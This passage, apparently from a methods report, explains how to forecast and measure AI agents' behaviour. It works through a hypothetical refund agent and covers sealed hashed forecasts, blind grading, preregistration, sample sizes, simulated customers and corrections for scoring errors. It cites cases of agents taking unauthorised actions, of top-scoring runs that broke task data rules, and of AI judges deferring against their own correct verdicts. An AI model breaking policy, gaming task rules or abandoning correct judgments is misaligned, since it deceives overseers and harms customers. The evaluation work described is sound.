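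Real models, like the invented agents P and Q, can pass the same tests and then behave differently. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string was correctly nested and had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while every invalid string had unequal numbers. A model could therefore succeed either by counting brackets or by checking that they were nested.

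All 270 models scored at least 99% on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as a closing bracket followed by an opening one. A model that only counts brackets should accept all of these, and 66 models did. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of them.

To predict which models would reject the misordered strings, the researchers looked at attention, the weights that set how much each symbol in the string contributes to a calculation. A transformer has several attention heads, each with its own weights. In some heads, the weights distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from all other positions. This distinction matters for nesting but not for counting, so the researchers predicted that models with such a head would check nesting. Among models with two or three layers,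 96% of those with a head that made this distinction on the familiar strings rejected more than half of the misordered ones. About a third of the models that rejected more than half had no such head.

When the researchers tested this sign on models left out at random, it had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.95 for a simpler forecast based only on training settings such as the number of layers. But when they left out every model with a particular combination of settings, the simpler forecast fell to 0.54, little better than guessing, while the forecast based on attention heads had an AUC of 0.73. Looking inside the models was therefore most useful when there were no results from similar models.

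Li and colleagues then made all the attention weights equal to test whether these heads caused the models to check nesting. Some heads consistently gave more weight to positions where too many brackets had closed, and models with these heads became worse at rejecting misordered strings after the change. Other heads gave more weight to those positions only when the string also ended with too many closed brackets. Models with this second kind of head became better at rejecting misordered strings, so the heads had been hindering that behaviour, even though having one was a sign that a model checked nesting.

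This reversal is weaker evidence about forecasting than it appears, because the researchers found it after sorting heads by their weights on the misordered strings, which a forecaster would not have. When the researchers instead sorted heads by their weights on familiar strings, making the weights equal tended to reduce the rejection of misordered strings for both kinds of head.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence that an internal feature can predict behavior without causing it. It tested 79 models that turn English statements into questions. Attention to the main verb's auxiliary, such as "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", predicted which models would handle unfamiliar sentence structures correctly, with an AUC of 0.76. Disabling the attention heads responsible changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Other parts of the models may have compensated,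 so the heads may still play a role.

Knowing what causes a behaviour can still help to predict it. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether language models would answer correctly in tasks such as recalling facts and following instructions. On unfamiliar inputs, internal features that helped to cause the answer gave better predictions than features chosen without regard to cause. Causal features may therefore be good candidates for forecasting, but a forecaster should still test how well each one predicts. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, similarly argue that claims about a model's internals must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive to count as evaluation.

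Li and colleagues' approach would be much harder to use on a refund agent. They knew in advance which two rules a model might learn, and they could compare many small models trained on the same task. A developer usually has one large model and no such list of rules. Internal states may also become informative too late for a forecast made before the run. In *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026), internal states predicted agents' unauthorised actions only weakly when the deciding fact appeared, but strongly just before the action.

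## Sealing the forecast and keeping people and graders blind

A forecast may come from experience, a language model, a regression or an agent's activations. Whatever its source, a correct forecast is good evidence only if the forecaster could not have known the outcome and nobody steered the outcome towards the forecast. For the refund agent, a six-step procedure guards against both problems.

1. Fix the agent. The team records the exact model version, settings, standing instructions and tools. It does the same for the simulated customer, the test tasks and the grading rubric, and changes none of them afterwards.
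2. Disclose the pilot runs. The team lists every trial it has made, including the prompts it tried and dropped.
3. Record the forecast. The forecaster writes down the four violation rates, the scoring rule and the rules for excluding episodes, then lodges a dated fingerprint of the file with an outside party.
4. Run the tasks. The team runs the number of episodes it committed to and keeps every log, including those of runs that crashed.
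5. Label the episodes. Graders who have not seen the forecast submit labels that they can't edit later.
6. Open the forecast. Anyone can now check the file against its fingerprint, and the analyst applies the scoring rule.

Graders label the episodes before the forecast is opened because some episodes are hard to classify. For example, an agent might grant store credit when the policy forbids a refund. A grader who has counted 19 violations in 100 episodes and knows that the forecast is 20% then has a reason to call the store credit a violation.

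### Recording a forecast without revealing it

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, which a function such as SHA-256 computes by turning a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single digit produces a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The forecaster can therefore publish the hash, keep the forecast secret from the graders, and later prove that the file has not changed.

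Hashing alone doesn't hide a short forecast. Four rates in whole percentages allow only about 104 million combinations, so a grader who knew the file's format could hash them all within minutes and find the match. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a contest in which AI agents forecast real events, prevents this by having each agent hash its probabilities together with a salt, a secret 32-byte value. The agent submits the hash before a deadline and later reveals the probabilities and the salt. A program then recomputes the hash to check that it matches.

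A hash shows what a file contained but not when it existed. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), an experiment on networks of language models, relied on hashes and timestamps in the project's own repository, which the paper acknowledges are local records and not a third-party registry. Readers have to trust these records, because people who control a computer can change its clock. A public registry such as OSF Registries provides a date that the researchers cannot alter.

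### What each person may know

Secrecy has to differ by role, since a grader needs the transcript and a forecaster must not see it.

| Role | May know | Should not know | Error this prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | How the agent works, its results in other conditions, a description of the test conditions | Any result from the test conditions | Presenting a known result as a prediction |
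| Task builder | The behaviour and features under study | The forecast rates | Making the customer more or less insistent until the rates fit |
| Grader | The refund policy, the rubric, the record of the episode | The forecast, the condition, the model, other graders' labels | Settling doubtful cases in the expected direction |
| Analyst | The scoring rule, and the labels with conditions under code letters | The forecast and the meaning of the letters, until exclusions are final | Dropping inconvenient episodes or switching to a more favourable test |

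In a small team, the same person may have to build the tasks and write the forecast. That person can't be blind to the forecast, so the team should at least freeze the tasks before forecasting starts.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes how to prepare a grader's material in a case much like the refund agent's. Annotators labelled episodes from τ²-bench using packets that contained the policy, the customer's situation, the transcript, and the tool calls that changed records. The packets left out the experimental condition, the model, the verdicts of four automatic evaluators, and the benchmark's answer. A separate file, which the annotators never saw, linked each packet to its episode.

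Language models need the same protection when they act as graders, even if they can check the facts. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the full record of an agent's work and tools for inspecting the result. Each model judged every case three times without a note and three times with one claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work. The note always contradicted the model's first verdict. Depending on the model and the type of task, it led the models to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, as instructed, but still marked the run as a failure.

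The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often when they took more steps to investigate. In 67% to 75% of these harmful changes, they had stated the right conclusion before deferring to the note. On four of the five datasets, notes alleging failure did more damage than notes alleging success. A forecast is a milder hint than an expert's supposed verdict on a particular episode, so its effect would probably be smaller. But even an offhand remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten. Brown and colleagues also tried simple countermeasures, which reduced the bias without removing it, whereas leaving the forecast out of the grader's prompt takes no extra work.

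Smaller clues can also bias graders. In *Value Leakage* (2026), AI graders chose among answers tagged with model names. The names biased their choices, but none of the 1,500 grading outputs the researchers examined mentioned this, so a grader's explanations are a poor way to check whether it was blind. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that file names can also shift language models' scores, and recommends scrambling all such metadata. Graders often scored a text lower when its file name gave no information about the author, so scrambling may lower scores overall, but it removes the differences between labels.

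### Limiting what the forecaster knows and does

Blinding the forecaster is harder, because forecasters need some information to make a forecast. Chan wants them to succeed only through insight into how a model's behaviour generalises, and he lists limits that might achieve this. An administrator could describe the test evaluations only in general terms, describe only some of them, or share fewer of the initial results. The administrator could also limit forecasters' contact with the model, their time or their computing power.

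These limits block different shortcuts. A forecaster with free access to the refund agent could write a similar customer, run the agent with it, and count the violations. A forecaster with enough computing power could train a similar model and observe its behavior instead, as Hubinger pointed out. A regulator testing a developer's understanding would want to forbid both.

Chan warns that overly strict limits could make accurate prediction impossible even for well-understood models. If the administrator describes the test only as "refund requests under pressure", forecasters can't give separate rates for cases with an urgent customer and cases with an absent supervisor. A low score could then reflect the vague description rather than a poor understanding of the model. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models predicted their own behavior better from the exact test items than from a description.

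An administrator could check the limits by including a system that everyone understands, such as a program that refuses every refund above $50. If the test description leaves out the amounts, nobody can predict what this program will do, and the description needs more detail. Chan suggests developers first experiment with different amounts of time, information and computing power internally, where little is at stake. They could also report a separate prediction for each amount of computing power.

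In *rTaste* (2026), a test of AI agents' research judgement, an agent designs five experiments and commits to them. After it has lost access to its tools, it must state the probability that each experiment will produce a result defined in advance. It therefore cannot redesign an experiment to suit its forecast or run a quick trial before answering.

### Vaccaro's 2,430 specifications

Even a perfectly sealed forecast does not show how the team arrived at the experiment. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that researchers who experiment on AI agents should preregister their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, as many psychologists now do. Her main reason is that these experiments involve many arbitrary choices and cost very little to repeat, so a team can try dozens of prompts in an afternoon and report only one.

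To illustrate the danger, she tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number mentioned beforehand. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five estimation questions and two rules for handling outliers. This gave 2,430 versions of the experiment, each of which a researcher could defend. She then calculated an anchoring index for each version, where 0 means no effect and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

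The results ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1, a stronger effect than people usually show. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported that language models anchor as people do, ignore the anchor, or move away from it. They could even have chosen three models from different families that all showed the effect and presented this as a test of robustness. Some of the spread probably reflects real differences between the nine models, and some may be random error. Vaccaro uses the simulation as an illustration and draws no conclusion about anchoring itself.

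The same freedom could make a false forecast about the refund agent appear correct. Suppose that urgency has no effect on violations, but the forecaster expects one and tries fifteen wordings of the customer's plea. If each wording has an independent 5% chance of producing a false positive, there is a 54% chance that at least one will appear to confirm the forecast.

Vaccaro's template has a field for each choice of this kind. Researchers give the exact model version (for example, gpt-4-0125-preview rather than GPT-4) and the date of access, since a provider may change a model's behaviour without changing its name. They copy every prompt word for word and state the settings that control randomness and the limits on output length, time and retries. If a language model will grade the responses, they add its version, its prompt and a procedure for handling disagreements.

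In the template, researchers also name the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it, and decide in advance how to treat refusals and malformed responses. This last choice can change the result. When 10 of 100 refund episodes crash and the agent breaks the policy in 18 of the other 90, the violation rate is 20% if the analyst excludes the crashes and 18% if the analyst counts them as episodes without a violation. Researchers who want to test robustness list every model and prompt beforehand and report the results for all of them. Finally, researchers attest that data collection has not begun.

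When a team can't settle the design without a pilot, the template lets researchers register a rule for choosing it in advance. In Vaccaro's example, they lengthen the context by 500 tokens (word fragments) if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, and switch to harder backup questions if it is above 90%. The refund team could decide that the customer will plead twice more if the agent never breaks the policy in the pilot. The forecaster would then give rates for both versions of the script.

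Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because expense no longer discourages researchers from searching for a version that works. She quotes and disagrees with Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Others would rely on published code. Anyone can rerun it to check that the reported version gives the reported result, but this doesn't show how many other versions the researchers tried first.

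### How blinding fails

Using public test items is the easiest way to unblind a forecast. Anyone can run an agent on a published benchmark and see the results before making a forecast. A forecasting model's training data may also include the results, a risk that *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) acknowledges in its own work. The safest remedy is a frozen test set, a collection of new tasks that the builder finishes before the forecast, keeps private and never edits. Publishing a salted hash of the set lets others confirm later that it did not change. Once results from the set are public, forecasters need a new one.

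A forecaster who has already run the agent under the test conditions is not blind either, and outsiders may be unable to tell. *Inside the Trap* (2026), a paper on the efficiency of software that serves language models, shows how hard this is to rule out. AI agents wrote the predictions and uploaded them to GitHub, a public code-hosting site. Some predictions arrived before anyone had submitted the experiment, some while it was running, and some after it had finished but before anyone had retrieved the results. Timing alone rules out a leak only for the first group. For one of the late predictions, the AI session directing the work searched the agents' tool records and found no access to the data. A separate scan of the agents' writing found no sign of the withheld results, but the paper acknowledges that such a scan can't prove nobody read them. A regulator would have more reason to trust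 access controls that it ran itself.

Developers can also make their forecasts come true by changing the agent. Suppose a developer predicts a 5% violation rate, finds 12% in private tests, and adds a line to the agent's instructions that brings the rate down to 5%. The reduction is real and may benefit customers, but the match no longer shows that the developer can predict the agent's behaviour, and the fix may fail in conditions nobody tuned it for. To prevent this, the developer should submit a frozen version of the agent before anyone outside the regulator learns what the test tasks are. Chan adds that a developer who runs the test evaluations might alter the results to match the predictions, so a regulator should either run the evaluations itself or make sure that the developer reports the results accurately.

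Graders can often infer information that was withheld from them. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), evaluators did not know which model or condition had produced each transcript, and each received the transcripts in a different random order. The researchers had also removed indicators of length, but evaluators could still see how long a conversation was, so the researchers tested whether length was associated with the ratings. This problem is worse in the refund test because a customer who says that rent is due today reveals the condition in the first message. For a rule as simple as "the agent issued a refund that the policy forbids", the team could show graders only the order, the policy and the tool calls, or let a program apply the rule.

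A team can also measure how well its blinding works. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 prompts about clinical trials with the treatment removed and asked it to guess the treatment. The model named the exact drug 20.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% by chance. For the refund agent, someone could give a language model the graders' packets and ask which of the four conditions each came from. If the conditions are equally common, a success rate well above 25% means the packets still contain clues.

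Clues matter only if they affect the labels, which a second round of grading can test. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) removed one layer of background information from the instructions given to its three AI graders, then had them score the same responses again to compare the two sets of scores. The researchers saved the graders' outputs in a file that allowed additions but no edits, which makes later tampering detectable.

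Changes after a pilot are harder to classify, because many of them improve the experiment. If the pilot shows that the agent never notices the supervisor's absence, the team should rewrite the instructions. The old forecast then describes a condition that no longer exists, so the forecaster needs to make and date a new forecast before the main runs. Both versions should stay on record, as they did when Williams and colleagues revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release. A dishonest team could pilot many versions, register only the one that worked and hide the pilots. Vaccaro accepts that no template can stop people from lying, but a signed statement about the pilots makes lying riskier, especially if the team must also share its raw logs.

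### Blind contests in protein research

Since 1994, biologists have dealt with many of these problems through CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years. Research groups predict the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers had previously tested their methods mostly on published structures. According to *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, this risked biasing the predictions towards the known answers even when researchers were careful. CASP instead uses structures that are not yet public, which laboratories have just determined or will soon determine.

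*Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) describes the seventh round, in which the organisers released 104 protein sequences and 253 groups took part. Leaks had been a problem in the previous round, so the organisers shortened the deadlines, usually to three weeks for human teams and 48 hours for automatic servers. The largest contributors of structures also arranged for the public database to withhold their structures for three weeks. Information about four targets still came out early, so the organisers cancelled those targets. A team testing an agent could likewise drop any condition whose results leak before the forecast. Its deadlines would have to be much shorter, though, because a batch of agent runs can take ten minutes.

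Each accepted prediction received an accession number as the record of which group had made it. A group could submit up to five predictions per protein but had to mark one as its best. Hashing alone sets no such limit, so a forecaster could seal twenty different forecasts for the refund agent, open only the closest one and never mention the others. A registry that displays every forecast sealed for a test, opened or not, would reveal this.

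CASP also separates assessors from participants. In the seventh round, the assessors learned which team had made which prediction only after they had presented their results to one another. The rules for the current round, in the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026), bar assessors from competing in the part they judge and participants from contacting assessors directly. Predictions have closed, and the results are due at the end of November 2026.

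These precautions make both successes and failures more believable. In 2020, the AI system AlphaFold2 predicted the structures of single proteins, often as accurately as experiments, as Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) recount in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. In the 2024 round, deep learning did no better than older methods at predicting RNA structures, despite claims that it had solved the problem.

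An equivalent contest for AI agents would be harder to protect. Determining a protein's structure takes a lot of laboratory work, so keeping the answer secret is usually enough. But anyone with access to an agent and the test tasks can get the answer by running the agent. Unlike a protein, an agent can also change, because its developer can retrain it. The organisers would therefore have to keep the tasks secret until all forecasts were submitted, and obtain a frozen copy of each agent before releasing any description of the tests.

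### The objection from exploration

Many important findings about AI systems came from exploratory work, and some, such as Betley and colleagues' discovery about insecure code, surprised even experts. Vaccaro takes seriously the worry that mandatory preregistration could discourage such work. Other fields have the same dispute. In *Registered report*, a survey of psychology researchers, 7% named discouraging or devaluing exploratory research as a drawback of preregistration, and 13% named it as a possible consequence of making preregistration mandatory.

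In physiology, Richter and colleagues recently argued that prespecified analysis plans do not suit exploratory experiments. Rasmussen, Bailey and Stewart (2026), in *Transparency as the foundation of discovery*, reply that researchers may explore freely if they describe the results as exploratory. But they can't keep their analysis flexible and also claim that their evidence is as strong as a test fixed in advance would provide. A 5% false-positive rate, for example, holds only if the researchers chose the test without looking at the data. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* adds that starting with exploration may be more efficient when there is no clear theory or the data are complex.

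For example, a researcher can spend a week provoking the refund agent however they like. If it gives in to customers who mention a sick child, the researcher can report that as a discovery, then forecast how often it will happen on new tasks and seal the forecast before running them.

The reply is convincing in principle, but writing a full plan still takes time, and journals and reviewers may still value confirmed predictions more than discoveries. Registration can also provide false assurance. Waldron and Allen (2022), in *Not all pre-registrations are equal*, warn that some formats allow flexibility while appearing to provide a confirmatory test. A registered forecast that urgency will "affect" the agent's behaviour, with no rate, direction or definition of a violation, would have this fault even if the forecaster had sealed it securely.

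## Running the simulated tasks and recording what the agent did

A correct sealed forecast can look wrong if a small test contains unusually many violations by chance, the simulated customer departs from its script, the scoring program has a bug, or the grader mislabels episodes. The refund team needs to know how far each problem could shift the measured rate before comparing it with the forecast.

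### How many episodes to run

The number of episodes depends on how small a difference the team wants to detect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models that also works for comparing two conditions. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of episodes needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two conditions with equal rates will appear to differ in 5% of tests. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. Telling a 5% rate from a 10% rate takes 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 episodes per condition. For the rates in the refund forecast, telling 8% from 20% would take about 130 episodes per condition, but telling 5% from 8% would take more than 1,000.

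A different calculation applies when the agent never breaks the policy. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no violations in 200 episodes is (1 − r)²⁰⁰, which is 5% when r is about 1.5%. Seeing none therefore rules out rates above about 1.5% with 95% confidence, which is enough to reject a forecast of 2% but not one of 1%. For n episodes, the limit is roughly 3/n, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

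### Repeated runs of the same task

Both calculations assume that the episodes are independent. Suppose the team writes ten refund tasks, runs each one 100 times and counts 200 violations in the 1,000 episodes. If the agent has a 20% chance of breaking the policy in every task, the standard error of the measured rate is about 1.3 points. But if it always breaks the policy in two tasks and never in the other eight, running each task once would have given the same 20%. The standard error is then about 13 points when the 20% is used as an estimate for refund requests in general.

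Most agents fall between these extremes. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent attempted 32 scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Miller's formula for the variance of the average is (V + W/K)/n, where n is the number of tasks, K is the number of runs per task, V measures how much the tasks' true rates differ, and W measures the random variation within a task. More runs per task reduce only the W/K term, while more tasks reduce the whole variance. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, which is V/(V + W). If this correlation is 0.5, an average over 430 episodes from 43 tasks run ten times each is about as precise as one over 78 independent episodes.

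Different tasks can also depend on each other, for example if the team makes ten by changing the names in one story. In one reading benchmark where many questions share a passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

Repeating one task makes sense when the forecast is about that task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on a single machine-learning task. Scores varied more between identical runs than the average scores did between combinations, and reliably telling the combinations apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. At that rate, a team that ran the task three times would have about a 90% chance of seeing no violation.

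An agent's scores can vary between runs even when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, is set to zero. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by running coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. Setting the temperature to zero also lowered one agent's average success rate, from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4%.

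### When the simulated customer changes the result

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64% to 80% across seven simulated customers. The agent attempted each task once with each customer, so chance could explain a few percentage points of this range, but not all of it.

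In 24.4% of the successful episodes, the simulated customer broke its own instructions, most often by volunteering information before the agent asked for it. These violations barely changed the success rate, but in successful episodes the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. A forecast about the agent's conduct could fail for this reason alone, because if customers give their name and phone number in the first message, nobody can observe whether the agent would have asked for them.

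Simulated customers also differ from people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns as a customer, compared with 15% for people, and simulated customers were generally less accusatory than people. A refund test with such a customer may put too little pressure on the agent. Better instructions may not fix this. When the researchers used their findings to rewrite one simulator's prompt, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell.

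Simulated runs can underestimate or overestimate how often an agent succeeds with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o succeeded with 31% of American participants on tasks where it had failed in all five simulated runs, and with 39% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five. Some of this error is probably chance, since tasks chosen for extreme results tend to give less extreme ones when repeated. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), so a single simulated customer cannot represent everyone.

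The refund team should read some transcripts from each condition to check that the customer followed the script. Removing every episode where the customer departed from it could introduce a new bias. For example, if customers tend to give up early when the agent refuses firmly, removing those episodes would raise the measured violation rate. The team can avoid this by reporting the rate with and without the episodes, and by repeating some tasks with a different simulated customer.

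### Chen's 4,320 episodes

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a registered experiment on whether the customer's language affects an agent's results. The experiment combined 30 τ-bench retail tasks, two languages (English and Chinese), six simulated customers, four agents and three repetitions, for 4,320 episodes. The agents appeared to succeed in 94.3% of the episodes, but the correct figure was 65.5%.

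The error came from the program that checks the database. It records the database as the agent left it, resets the database, carries out the correct solution, and compares the two results. It doesn't restore the agent's version afterward, so the correct solution stays in the database. This does no harm in τ-bench's own software, which uses the result of the first check. But Chen's software scored each episode separately after the session ended, when the database already contained the correct solution. The program therefore compared the correct solution with itself, and even an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

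Chen couldn't reproduce the original episodes, because the provider offered neither fixed model versions nor a way to repeat random choices. But the logs contained every tool call, so he replayed the calls on a clean database and compared the final states. All 33,402 tool responses matched the originals exactly, but database passes fell from 4,194 to 2,883. Success is counted separately because it also requires the agent to tell the customer certain facts.

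| Agent | Success as first recorded | Success after correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

A correct forecast of 64% for DeepSeek would have seemed 34 points too low. Correcting the fault moved DeepSeek from first place to third, about 9 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus (95% interval: 2 to 16 points). The two leading Qwen models remained too close to rank.

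Even with correct scoring, the language of the simulation affected one agent's behaviour. Chen counted an episode as a collapse if the agent gave at least five replies in a row of at most two tokens each, without calling a tool. In the retail tasks, this agent collapsed in 6.5% of episodes with an English-speaking customer and 13.2% with a Chinese-speaking one. In a later experiment with airline tasks, the rates were 9.7% in English and 4.3% in Chinese, so a forecast based on the retail result would have predicted the wrong direction for the effect.

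Chen also translated the documents the agent reads. Translating the policy, tool descriptions and error messages into Chinese reduced collapses from 9.8% to 1.8%, and translating only the tool descriptions reduced them to 0.6%. He had predicted that the error messages would matter most, but they mattered least. The comparison is not very reliable, because he ran the versions on different days and the provider may have changed the models in between.

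The study departed from its registered plan in two main ways. The airline experiment was meant to include an agent from another company, but Chen dropped that agent after 120 pilot episodes in which it never collapsed. A stopping rule set in advance allowed this, but dropping the agent halved the experiment and left him unable to show that the effect extends beyond one agent. He had also planned to have a language model review 200 collapsed episodes, but found only 106 and used them all. He added the airline, translation and review experiments after the main one, but fixed their designs before running them.

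To see whether simple tests could catch scoring faults, Chen introduced 21 versions of seven kinds of fault into the scoring of three sets of tasks. Two were τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, which share one scoring program, and the third was an artificial set written from scratch. His tests caught 54 of the 57 cases in which the fault produced a detectable change. He wrote the faults himself, so the tests may do worse on unfamiliar ones. He also couldn't use the tests on a second benchmark because he couldn't reconstruct the correct final state from its records.

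### Three ways to label an episode

A program can label an episode from the final state of the environment. This method is inexpensive and consistent, and it works for questions such as whether an improper refund remains in the records. It misses an improper refund that the agent issued and then reversed, so the refund team should also have the program check the log of tool calls. The program can also mark a valid solution as a failure because it differs from the expected one. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the people playing customers rated 71% of τ-bench's failed episodes as successes, and 33% of its passed episodes as failures or only partial successes. Their ratings are not necessarily more accurate than τ-bench's, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids.

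People can read the whole transcript and notice things the database doesn't record, such as a false promise or an invented reason for a refund. But reading is slow, and readers make mistakes and disagree. At least two people should independently label some of the same episodes, without seeing the forecast, so the team can measure how often they disagree.

A language model can read thousands of transcripts, but it can miss obvious failures. Jain and Sandhu found 54 phone-support episodes in which the simulated customer had skipped a required action, and in 20 of them their grader had passed the customer on a rule directly about that action. The simulated customer's own opinion is no more reliable. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a simulated user asked for a logo and a banner, then reported being about equally satisfied with an agent that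 delivered image files and one that delivered only prompts for making them.

Searching files with programs and reading them work well in combination. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used programs to search every delivered file for signs of rule-breaking, then read each file the programs flagged. They cleared seven, including four that the programs had flagged by mistake.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

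A grader can miss real violations, which lowers the measured rate, or flag compliant episodes, which raises it. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of real violations it flags. Its specificity, c, is the share of compliant episodes it passes. If the true violation rate is θ, the grader flags a share p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ) of all episodes. The table shows what a grader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would report, on average, if the refund forecast were exactly right.

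| Condition | True rate | Rate reported by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pressure | 2% | 6.5% |
| No supervisor | 5% | 8.8% |
| Urgency | 8% | 11% |
| Both pressures | 20% | 20% |

The forecast would appear too low in three of the four conditions. With a supervisor available, urgency would appear to multiply violations by 1.7 instead of 4. False alarms outnumber missed violations when violations are rare, and the reverse is true when they are common. For this grader, the two are equal when the true violation rate is exactly 20%.

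Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the calculation with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978: θ = (p + c − 1)/(s + c − 1). To estimate s and c, people label a separate set of episodes and the team compares their labels with the grader's. The set should include some episodes that the grader did not flag, because otherwise its sensitivity would appear to be 100%. The method treats the human labels as correct, so mistakes in them carry over into the result.

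For example, suppose people find 100 violations and 200 compliant episodes. The grader flags 80 of the violations and passes 190 of the compliant episodes, so s is 0.80 and c is 0.95. In the main test, it flags 28 of the 430 episodes with neither pressure (6.5%). The corrected rate is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015/0.75 = 2%, which matches the forecast.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues' 95% interval, which allows for random error in both sets of episodes, runs from 0% to about 7%, so the result fits the forecast of 2% but would also fit a forecast of 5%. When violations are this rare, people could read all 28 flagged episodes, of which about 21 are probably false alarms. If they confirm seven violations, the team can divide by the sensitivity to allow for those the grader missed, which gives 7/0.80 = 8.75 violations, again 2% of 430.

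This interval also assumes that episodes are independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, accounts for dependence by repeatedly drawing whole papers at random, drawing new values for the grader's error rates, and recalculating the corrected rate. The refund team could do the same with whole tasks.

The correction becomes unreliable when the grader is weak. If s is 0.5 and c is 0.6, the denominator is only 0.1, so a 2-point error in the observed rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that using the same error rates for several models assumes the grader judges them all equally well. Using the same rates across conditions makes a similar assumption. A grader might excuse more violations when the customer sounds desperate, so the team should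 estimate the grader's error rates separately for urgent and calm customers.

A weak grader is especially misleading when it flags nothing, because the correction can't recover a rate from zero flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader of customer transactions that recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If a grader caught 20% of violations and flagged none of 200 episodes, the true violation rate could still be about 7%.

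### Checks to make before blaming the forecaster

The team should make these checks before it opens the forecast. If it looks for errors only after a forecast appears to fail, it will miss errors that make a bad forecast appear correct.

1. Score an episode in which the agent does nothing and one in which it follows the correct solution. The first should fail and the second should pass.
2. Score several finished episodes twice, in a different order the second time. The verdicts should not change.
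3. Replay the logged tool calls on a clean copy of the database and compare the final states.
4. Check that the model version, settings, instructions and tools match the frozen ones throughout the test.
5. Read transcripts from each condition to confirm that urgent customers pleaded urgency, calm ones did not, and the agent learned whether a supervisor was available.
6. Count crashes, timeouts and stalled conversations separately for each condition.
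7. Repeat some tasks with a different simulated customer.
8. Have people label a sample of episodes from each condition, then correct the rates for the grader's errors.
9. Calculate the uncertainty from the number of independent tasks as well as the number of episodes, and check whether the test could have detected the predicted difference.

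## Scoring the forecast against the observed behaviour

Suppose the refund team has run 200 episodes in each condition, with each episode on a different task, and people have checked every label. The team opens the forecast and compares it with the counts.

| Condition | Forecast | Violations in 200 episodes | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pressure | 2% | 3 | 1.5% | 0.5% to 4.3% |
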